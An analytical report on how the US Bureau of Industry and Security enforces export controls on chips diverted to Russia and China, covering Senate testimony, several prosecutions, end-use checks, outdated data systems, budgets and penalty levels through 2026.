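Blumenthal, a former prosecutor, conceded at the hearing that the need to prove intent makes criminal cases against companies difficult. A manufacturer may be able to infer from a surge in exports to Kazakhstan that somebody is diverting its chips, but the surge does not show that a particular employee knew a particular order was going to Russia. If the chips pass through a distributor and one or two trading companies, the manufacturer can plausibly say it did not know where they were going.

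The standard for civil penalties is lower. BIS can fine a company for a violation without proving knowledge, and can seek a larger fine if the violation was "knowing". Under the export regulations, knowledge can include awareness of a high probability that something is true, and BIS can infer that awareness from a "willful avoidance of facts".

In September 2024, Blumenthal accused the chip companies of "willful ignorance", according to Export Compliance Daily (2024). His staff wrote, more cautiously, that companies which keep supplying distributors with inadequate controls "may be in violation of law". In a second report that December, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations criticised BIS for bringing too few cases for knowing violations.

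### The Brooklyn case

Prosecutors have had more success against the people who buy the parts, because buyers have to lie and often leave a record of it. In his written statement, Kurland described the October 2023 arrests of Nikolay Goltsev, Salimdzhon Nasriddinov and Kristina Puzyreva, all of whom later pleaded guilty.

Goltsev, who lived in Montreal, ran the scheme through two Brooklyn companies, SH Brothers and SN Electronics. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Canadian National Sentenced to 40 Months for Multimillion-Dollar Export Control Scheme*, he bought components from American manufacturers and distributors and had them delivered to addresses in Brooklyn. The group then shipped them to front companies in Turkey, Hong Kong, India, China and the UAE, which sent them on to Russia. SH Brothers made hundreds of shipments worth more than $7 million in total.

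The suppliers therefore saw a customer in New York, so Kurland's warning sign about new foreign companies would not have helped them much. At least one supplier did ask questions. In February 2023, Goltsev advised a co-defendant to "write something more substantial" to an American company so that the questions would stop. The co-defendant asked whether to name a Chinese end user, and Goltsev agreed. Messages like these gave prosecutors proof of intent, which is hard to find in a manufacturer's sales figures.

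Kurland told the senators in writing that some of the parts had the same make, model and part number as ones found in Russian equipment in Ukraine. The Justice Department later went further, saying that components the group had shipped were themselves in captured Russian weapons. The department's list of this equipment, quoted in the trade publication WorldECR (2024), includes Ka-52 helicopters, Orlan-10 drones and T-72B3 tanks.

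Goltsev's wife, Puzyreva, received a 24-month prison sentence in July 2024 for conspiring to launder the proceeds. Goltsev received 40 months in January 2025, a sixth of the 20-year maximum, while Nasriddinov was still awaiting sentencing. Kurland, by then acting assistant secretary, cited a text message in which Puzyreva had predicted that they would get rich. "Instead, they got jail time," he said. The government had also seized about $1.68 million.

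### Two other routes

Maxim Marchenko, a Russian living in Hong Kong, bought small, high-resolution displays that can go into rifle scopes and night-vision goggles, and told American distributors that they were for purposes such as medical research. He used shell companies with generic names such as Alice Components and Neway Technologies, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Russian Man Gets 3 Years in Prison for Sending Dual-Use Micro-Displays* (2024). The companies also hid the source of the money, and the U.S. Department of Justice traced more than $1.6 million that they sent to the United States between May 2022 and August 2023. Marchenko had pleaded guilty by the time Kurland testified, and in July 2024 a judge sentenced him to three years in prison.

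Ilya Kahn, a citizen of the United States, Israel and Russia, owned two companies in California and Brooklyn. Their supposed business included testing silicon wafers for military, avionics and space customers, so suppliers would expect them to order specialised chips. According to the IRS's *Businessman pleads guilty to export, tax charges*, both were fronts for supplying Elvees, a leading Russian chip developer under US sanctions. When agents arrested Kahn in January 2024, prosecutors alleged that he had moved hundreds of thousands of semiconductors through businesses in China and elsewhere. He pleaded guilty that November to conspiring to break the export control law and to attempted tax evasion.

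Courts have continued to impose sentences in this range. In February 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice (2026) announced prison terms of three years and one year for the owner and a senior employee of a Virginia company that had illegally exported technology to Russia. People who stay abroad may avoid prison. Choi, the Justice Department witness, told Hassan that it is sometimes difficult to hold people criminally accountable in China and Hong Kong.

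### Is less getting through?

KSE Institute's customs figures, which cover battlefield goods from all countries, suggest that the controls worked well at first and then much less so. Russia imported $1.04 billion of these goods a month before the sanctions. Monthly imports averaged $565 million in the first six months after the invasion, then recovered to $932 million between January and October 2023, only 10% below the pre-sanctions level. The Brooklyn group's $7 million of shipments would be less than 1% of a month's imports at the 2023 rate.

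These figures measure spending, so if middlemen raised their prices, Russia received fewer components for the same sum, and the controls hurt it more than a 10% fall suggests. However, Russia was still obtaining new chips as well as using up old stock. Damien Spleeters of Conflict Armament Research testified in February 2024 that a growing share of the American chips in downed Russian weapons dated from after the invasion.

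The figures end in 2023, so they cannot show whether the letters Kurland described or the changes the manufacturers made in 2024 reduced the flow. In December 2024, Blumenthal was still citing news reports that the Russian military was getting Texas Instruments parts through front companies in Hong Kong.

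## The limits of enforcement: staff, foreign checks and data

When senators asked Kurland what would stop more diversion, he usually asked for more people. Export Enforcement had about 200 agents and analysts in April 2024, according to the hearing transcript from the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs. Homeland Security Investigations (HSI) had more than 6,800 special agents, but they enforce over 400 federal laws, including export controls.

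Some of Kurland's operation also depended on temporary funding. BIS had one officer in Taiwan, funded for a single year by a supplemental that Congress had approved because of the war in Ukraine, and it was asking Congress to make the post permanent. HSI had four people there. Kurland's office was also piloting an AI tool with money from outside the bureau's base budget, and he wanted $3 million in fiscal year 2025 to continue the pilot. He hoped such tools would combine classified, government and public data so that an analyst could spot a violation from a desk.

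Kurland told Senator Jacky Rosen that more analysts identify more violations, and that more officers abroad carry out more checks, which give investigators leads. He said the Ukraine money had shown this, but he offered no before-and-after figures. He reported record numbers of foreign checks, criminal convictions and denial orders, which fit his argument. But the United States had also imposed sweeping new controls on Russia in 2022, so there were more violations to find. His claim is plausible, but the record numbers alone can't show how much of the increase came from extra staff.

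### How an end-use check works

During an end-use check, BIS officials establish whether the foreign business is genuine and whether it received the goods. If it did, they ask whether it used or re-exported them. Kurland explained the process to Senate staff in a June 2024 briefing, which the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations summarised in its December report.

The officials then give the company one of three ratings. "Favorable" means they detected no violation. "Unfavorable" means they found one, or that the company gave false information. "Unverified" means they could not tell, perhaps because they could not find the company or account for the goods. About 25% of checks end in an unfavorable or unverified rating. BIS aims its checks at buyers it already has reason to worry about, so this rate cannot be applied to trade as a whole.

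After an unfavourable check, BIS puts the company on an internal watch list. Enforcement staff do not have time to study every licence application in detail, so they use the list to decide which ones to read closely. BIS may then deny a licence or add the company to the Unverified List or the Entity List. It also sends agents from the nearest US field office to ask the exporter what it knew. If the exporter was unaware of the problem, the agents try to "knowledge them up", which also makes it harder for the exporter to plead ignorance next time.

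BIS had 11 export control officers to do most of this work. According to Kurland's written statement (2024), two were in Beijing, two in Frankfurt, and one each in Dubai, Helsinki, Hong Kong, Istanbul, New Delhi, Singapore and Taipei. Each officer covered the surrounding region. For countries outside those regions, BIS sent Sentinel teams of two agents, who carried out 25 to 30 checks in a week. At five or six checks per working day, they had little time to examine a complicated business. The teams had no budget line of their own, and BIS could send them to a given country only every two or three years.

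### The 60-day deadlines

By October 2022, China had not allowed an end-use check for more than two years. That month, Assistant Secretary Axelrod introduced a policy with two 60-day deadlines. Once BIS asks for a check, the foreign government has 60 days to make it possible. If it does not, BIS may put the company on the Unverified List. If another 60 days pass without a completed check, BIS may move the company to the Entity List.

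The policy punishes a company for its government's delay. This gives the government a reason to cooperate, because its own businesses lose access to American goods, though it may seem unfair to the company. The written policy lets BIS decide each case, but at the hearing Kurland made the first step sound automatic, saying that BIS "would" list a company after 60 days.

Kurland reported that BIS had completed more than 130 checks in China since the policy began. BIS had carried out the policy's threat in 2023, adding 31 parties in China to the Unverified List because checks on them had not been scheduled in time. Kurland credited the policy with clearing the backlog. It probably helped a good deal, but China also lifted its pandemic restrictions during this period, which would have made visits easier anyway.

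### What the checks cover

In answer to a question about access, Kurland told Senator Hassan that BIS had "no issues" conducting checks anywhere in the world. His answer did not address how much trade the checks covered.

In 2023, BIS carried out more than 1,500 checks in over 60 countries, its highest total ever. It carried out about 130 checks in China over about 18 months. Even if each had covered a different licence, the total would equal only 4% of the number of licences BIS approved for China in 2022. For Russia, BIS carried out 1,304 checks related to diversion over two fiscal years, while Russia imported the battlefield goods it most wanted in more than 800,000 transactions in ten months of 2023. A visit to one trading company can shed light on hundreds of its orders, which narrows the gap between checks and trade, but the gap is still very large.

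The checks were also unevenly spread. Over those two years, BIS did five in Armenia and none in Georgia, although the four big American chipmakers' combined exports to the two countries nearly doubled from 2021 to 2022. Officials told the Senate staff that they would do significantly more checks if they could hire more officers. The Ukraine money had paid for some extra visits, but BIS could not use it for work on China. A former BIS official told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the bureau had one employee proficient in Mandarin during their time there.

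More officers would not solve every problem. Kurland said most partner governments ask for a list of the companies BIS wants to visit, and many send their own people along. This helps with access and local knowledge, but someone might warn the company. A dishonest buyer with several weeks' notice could borrow back goods it had already sold. A buyer could also pass the check and sell the goods the following month. BIS also has to know about a buyer before it can visit. In Operation Gatekeeper, Hsu told Lenovo that the user of his first order was in the United States, so nobody had a reason to request a check abroad.

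### Licensing and customs abroad

BIS also relies on foreign governments' export controls to catch goods that US officers never see, so Kurland worried about the lack of contact between those governments' licensing and enforcement officials.

Suppose a company in a partner country sends controlled machine tools to Hong Kong without applying for a licence. The licensing office has no application to examine, so it does not learn of the sale. Customs officers may see the shipment but not realise that it needed a licence, or that the licensing office had recently turned down another sale to the same buyer. Hassan also noted that many foreign customs agencies have no police powers. Even an officer who recognises the shipment may have to pass the case to someone else, and the goods may be gone by then.

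BIS was trying to get around this by obtaining the data itself. It had an arrangement with the European Anti-Fraud Office, which has access to customs data from all 27 EU countries, and an analyst working inside Canada's border agency. Such arrangements let BIS look for suspicious exports that a partner missed, but they do less to make the partner's own offices communicate with each other, which was the problem Kurland had described.

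### Computer systems from 2006

BIS handles both licensing and enforcement, but its staff struggled to search its records. In August 2024, BIS demonstrated its computer systems to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, whose staff found that the core systems dated from 2006 and had received only patchwork repairs.

The licensing database let staff search for only one company at a time. Some fields required an exact match, so a search for "Inc." could miss a company listed as "Incorporated". The system also left relevant records out of its results. To get a complete answer, several analysts would run overlapping searches, export the results to Excel and compare their spreadsheets. Investigators kept case files in a separate system that could not search the text inside documents or accept Excel files.

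These failures matter because smugglers routinely change company names. The failures also waste staff time. In a 2022 study that Kurland endorsed at the hearing, CSIS reported that BIS staff spent about 80% of their time looking for data and 20% analysing it. If better software cut searching to 60% of their time, the same staff would have twice as much time for analysis.

Officials estimated that modern systems would cost $100 million, either at once or over four years. The AI pilot would have been a poor substitute, because a tool that relies on incomplete search results will miss the same records a person would. The need for modern systems is the best-supported part of Kurland's case for more money, since the Senate staff saw the problem firsthand.

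### Making companies track their goods

Senator Romney told the witnesses that federal dollars were "hard to come by" and suggested giving some of the work to companies instead of relying on a bigger budget. Under his proposal, a company that sold certain highly sensitive items to a country outside the export control coalition would have to know where they were and report how many it had sent, to whom and where they had gone. The company might need staff in the country and an audit to prove this, and the government would fine it heavily if it could not.

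Kurland told Senator Blumenthal that chipmakers should arrange with their distributors to track the final users of their parts. But when Romney then proposed making something similar compulsory for the most sensitive goods, Kurland declined to discuss policy and said again that he needed analysts, agents and officers abroad.

Tracking would be more practical for AI chips than for the components found in Russian weapons. An AI chip costs tens of thousands of dollars and usually sits in a data centre, so a seller could afford to track it. Tracking every cheap converter or amplifier through several layers of dealers would cost far more relative to its price.

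The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would apply a similar idea to AI chips. As introduced, the bill would require exported advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location, and exporters would have to tell BIS if they learned of a diversion. BIS could then learn that a chip sold to Malaysia was running in Shenzhen without having to send anyone to check. Smugglers would have a strong incentive to disable the feature or fake its readings, and customers may worry that hackers could exploit it. BIS also couldn't use location data to detect a Chinese company renting chips that had stayed in Malaysia.

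### The Senate's criticism of BIS

In December 2024, Blumenthal's staff agreed with Kurland that BIS needed more money. Adjusted for inflation, its core budget had barely changed since 2010. The staff compared this with a 58% rise in US exports, but the comparison is weak because the export figure appears not to be adjusted for inflation. Licence applications are a better guide to the bureau's workload, and they rose from about 20,000 in 2012 to more than 40,000 in 2023. BIS, whose whole budget was $191 million, wanted about $75 million more a year, on top of the $100 million for computers.

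The staff thought money was only part of the explanation. They found that BIS could require chip companies to run compliance programmes with specific features but had chosen to rely on voluntary guidelines. Between the start of fiscal year 2022 and May 2024, BIS reviewed the compliance plans of only four semiconductor-related companies, which did not include AMD, Analog Devices, Intel or Texas Instruments. BIS officials argued that companies respond faster to a request than to a regulation. The staff accepted that AMD and the other three manufacturers had acted quickly when asked, but thought such large companies should have taken many of the steps on their own.

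BIS also warned the subcommittee several times that asking the manufacturers for certain records might discourage them from cooperating. The staff objected that this amounted to a regulator asking Congress to go easier on the companies it regulates. They had a point, because if BIS depends on a company's goodwill, it has a reason to avoid confronting that company.

The staff also criticized Kurland's side of the bureau. They reported that BIS had never used the "high probability" standard to charge a company with a knowing violation, citing Kurland's written answers after the April hearing, among other sources. In January 2024, Axelrod had said BIS was on the "cusp" of announcing bigger fines, but the staff noted that none had followed in 11 months.

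The staff suggested some remedies that would cost BIS little, such as making chip companies pay for regular outside reviews of their compliance, as money transfer businesses must do under anti-money-laundering laws. Bringing cases over what a company should have known is more expensive, because investigators must go through years of emails and sales records. BIS's shortage of staff can therefore explain why it did not bring some of these cases, but not why it left compliance programmes voluntary.

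### Budgets and penalties since 2024

In March 2025, the White House budget office withheld $20 million, or 10.5% of BIS's budget, in emergency funds that Congress had approved for the bureau, according to the Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*. The Republican chair and Democratic vice chair of the Senate Appropriations Committee challenged the decision, and a group of Democratic senators called it illegal.

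The administration then asked Congress to increase Export Enforcement's funding by 123% for 2026. Congress provided more money, but David Peters, the assistant secretary for export enforcement, told a House subcommittee in February 2026 that "our resources are spread thin". Peters (2026) said he would use the new funds to hire staff and improve data analysis, much as Kurland had wanted to do two years earlier.

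Peters also argued that enforcement pays for itself, a point Kurland had not made. In fiscal year 2025, Export Enforcement received $87 million and generated about $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution, more than three times its funding. That return may persuade a budget committee, but it is a poor measure of whether chips are reaching China, because a few large settlements can produce most of a year's revenue and undetected schemes bring in nothing.

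BIS has responded to the complaint that its fines are too small. Besides the $252 million Applied Materials settlement, Peters cited a $95 million penalty against Cadence Design Systems for exports to companies on the Entity List. He also asked Congress to raise the maximum penalty, whose fixed amount had reached about $374,000. He compared it with the arms export law, which allows about $1.2 million per violation.

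Because BIS can already seek twice the value of a transaction, raising the fixed amount to $1.2 million would increase the maximum penalty only for transactions worth less than $600,000. That could help against people who send small boxes of components to Russia. Congress would have to raise the multiple to increase the maximum penalty for a large sale of AI servers.

While penalties have risen, BIS has been doing less to help companies follow the rules. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* noted that government training and outreach had slowed. In November, Powers (2026) also wrote in *Mind the Gap* that the Commerce Department was engaging less with industry, and set out four steps to keep the burden on companies manageable. This is a change from Kurland's approach, which treated companies as the first line of defence. Large fines give a company a reason to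 look for suspicious buyers, but its staff still need to know what to look for, and BIS often has that information first.

The rules are also becoming harder to follow and enforce. *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (Kurland, 2026) discusses what a rule issued that month means for industry and for competition with China. The rule extended the licence requirement for AI chips to five more countries. When Kurland testified in 2024, Singapore was the only one of the five with a resident BIS officer.
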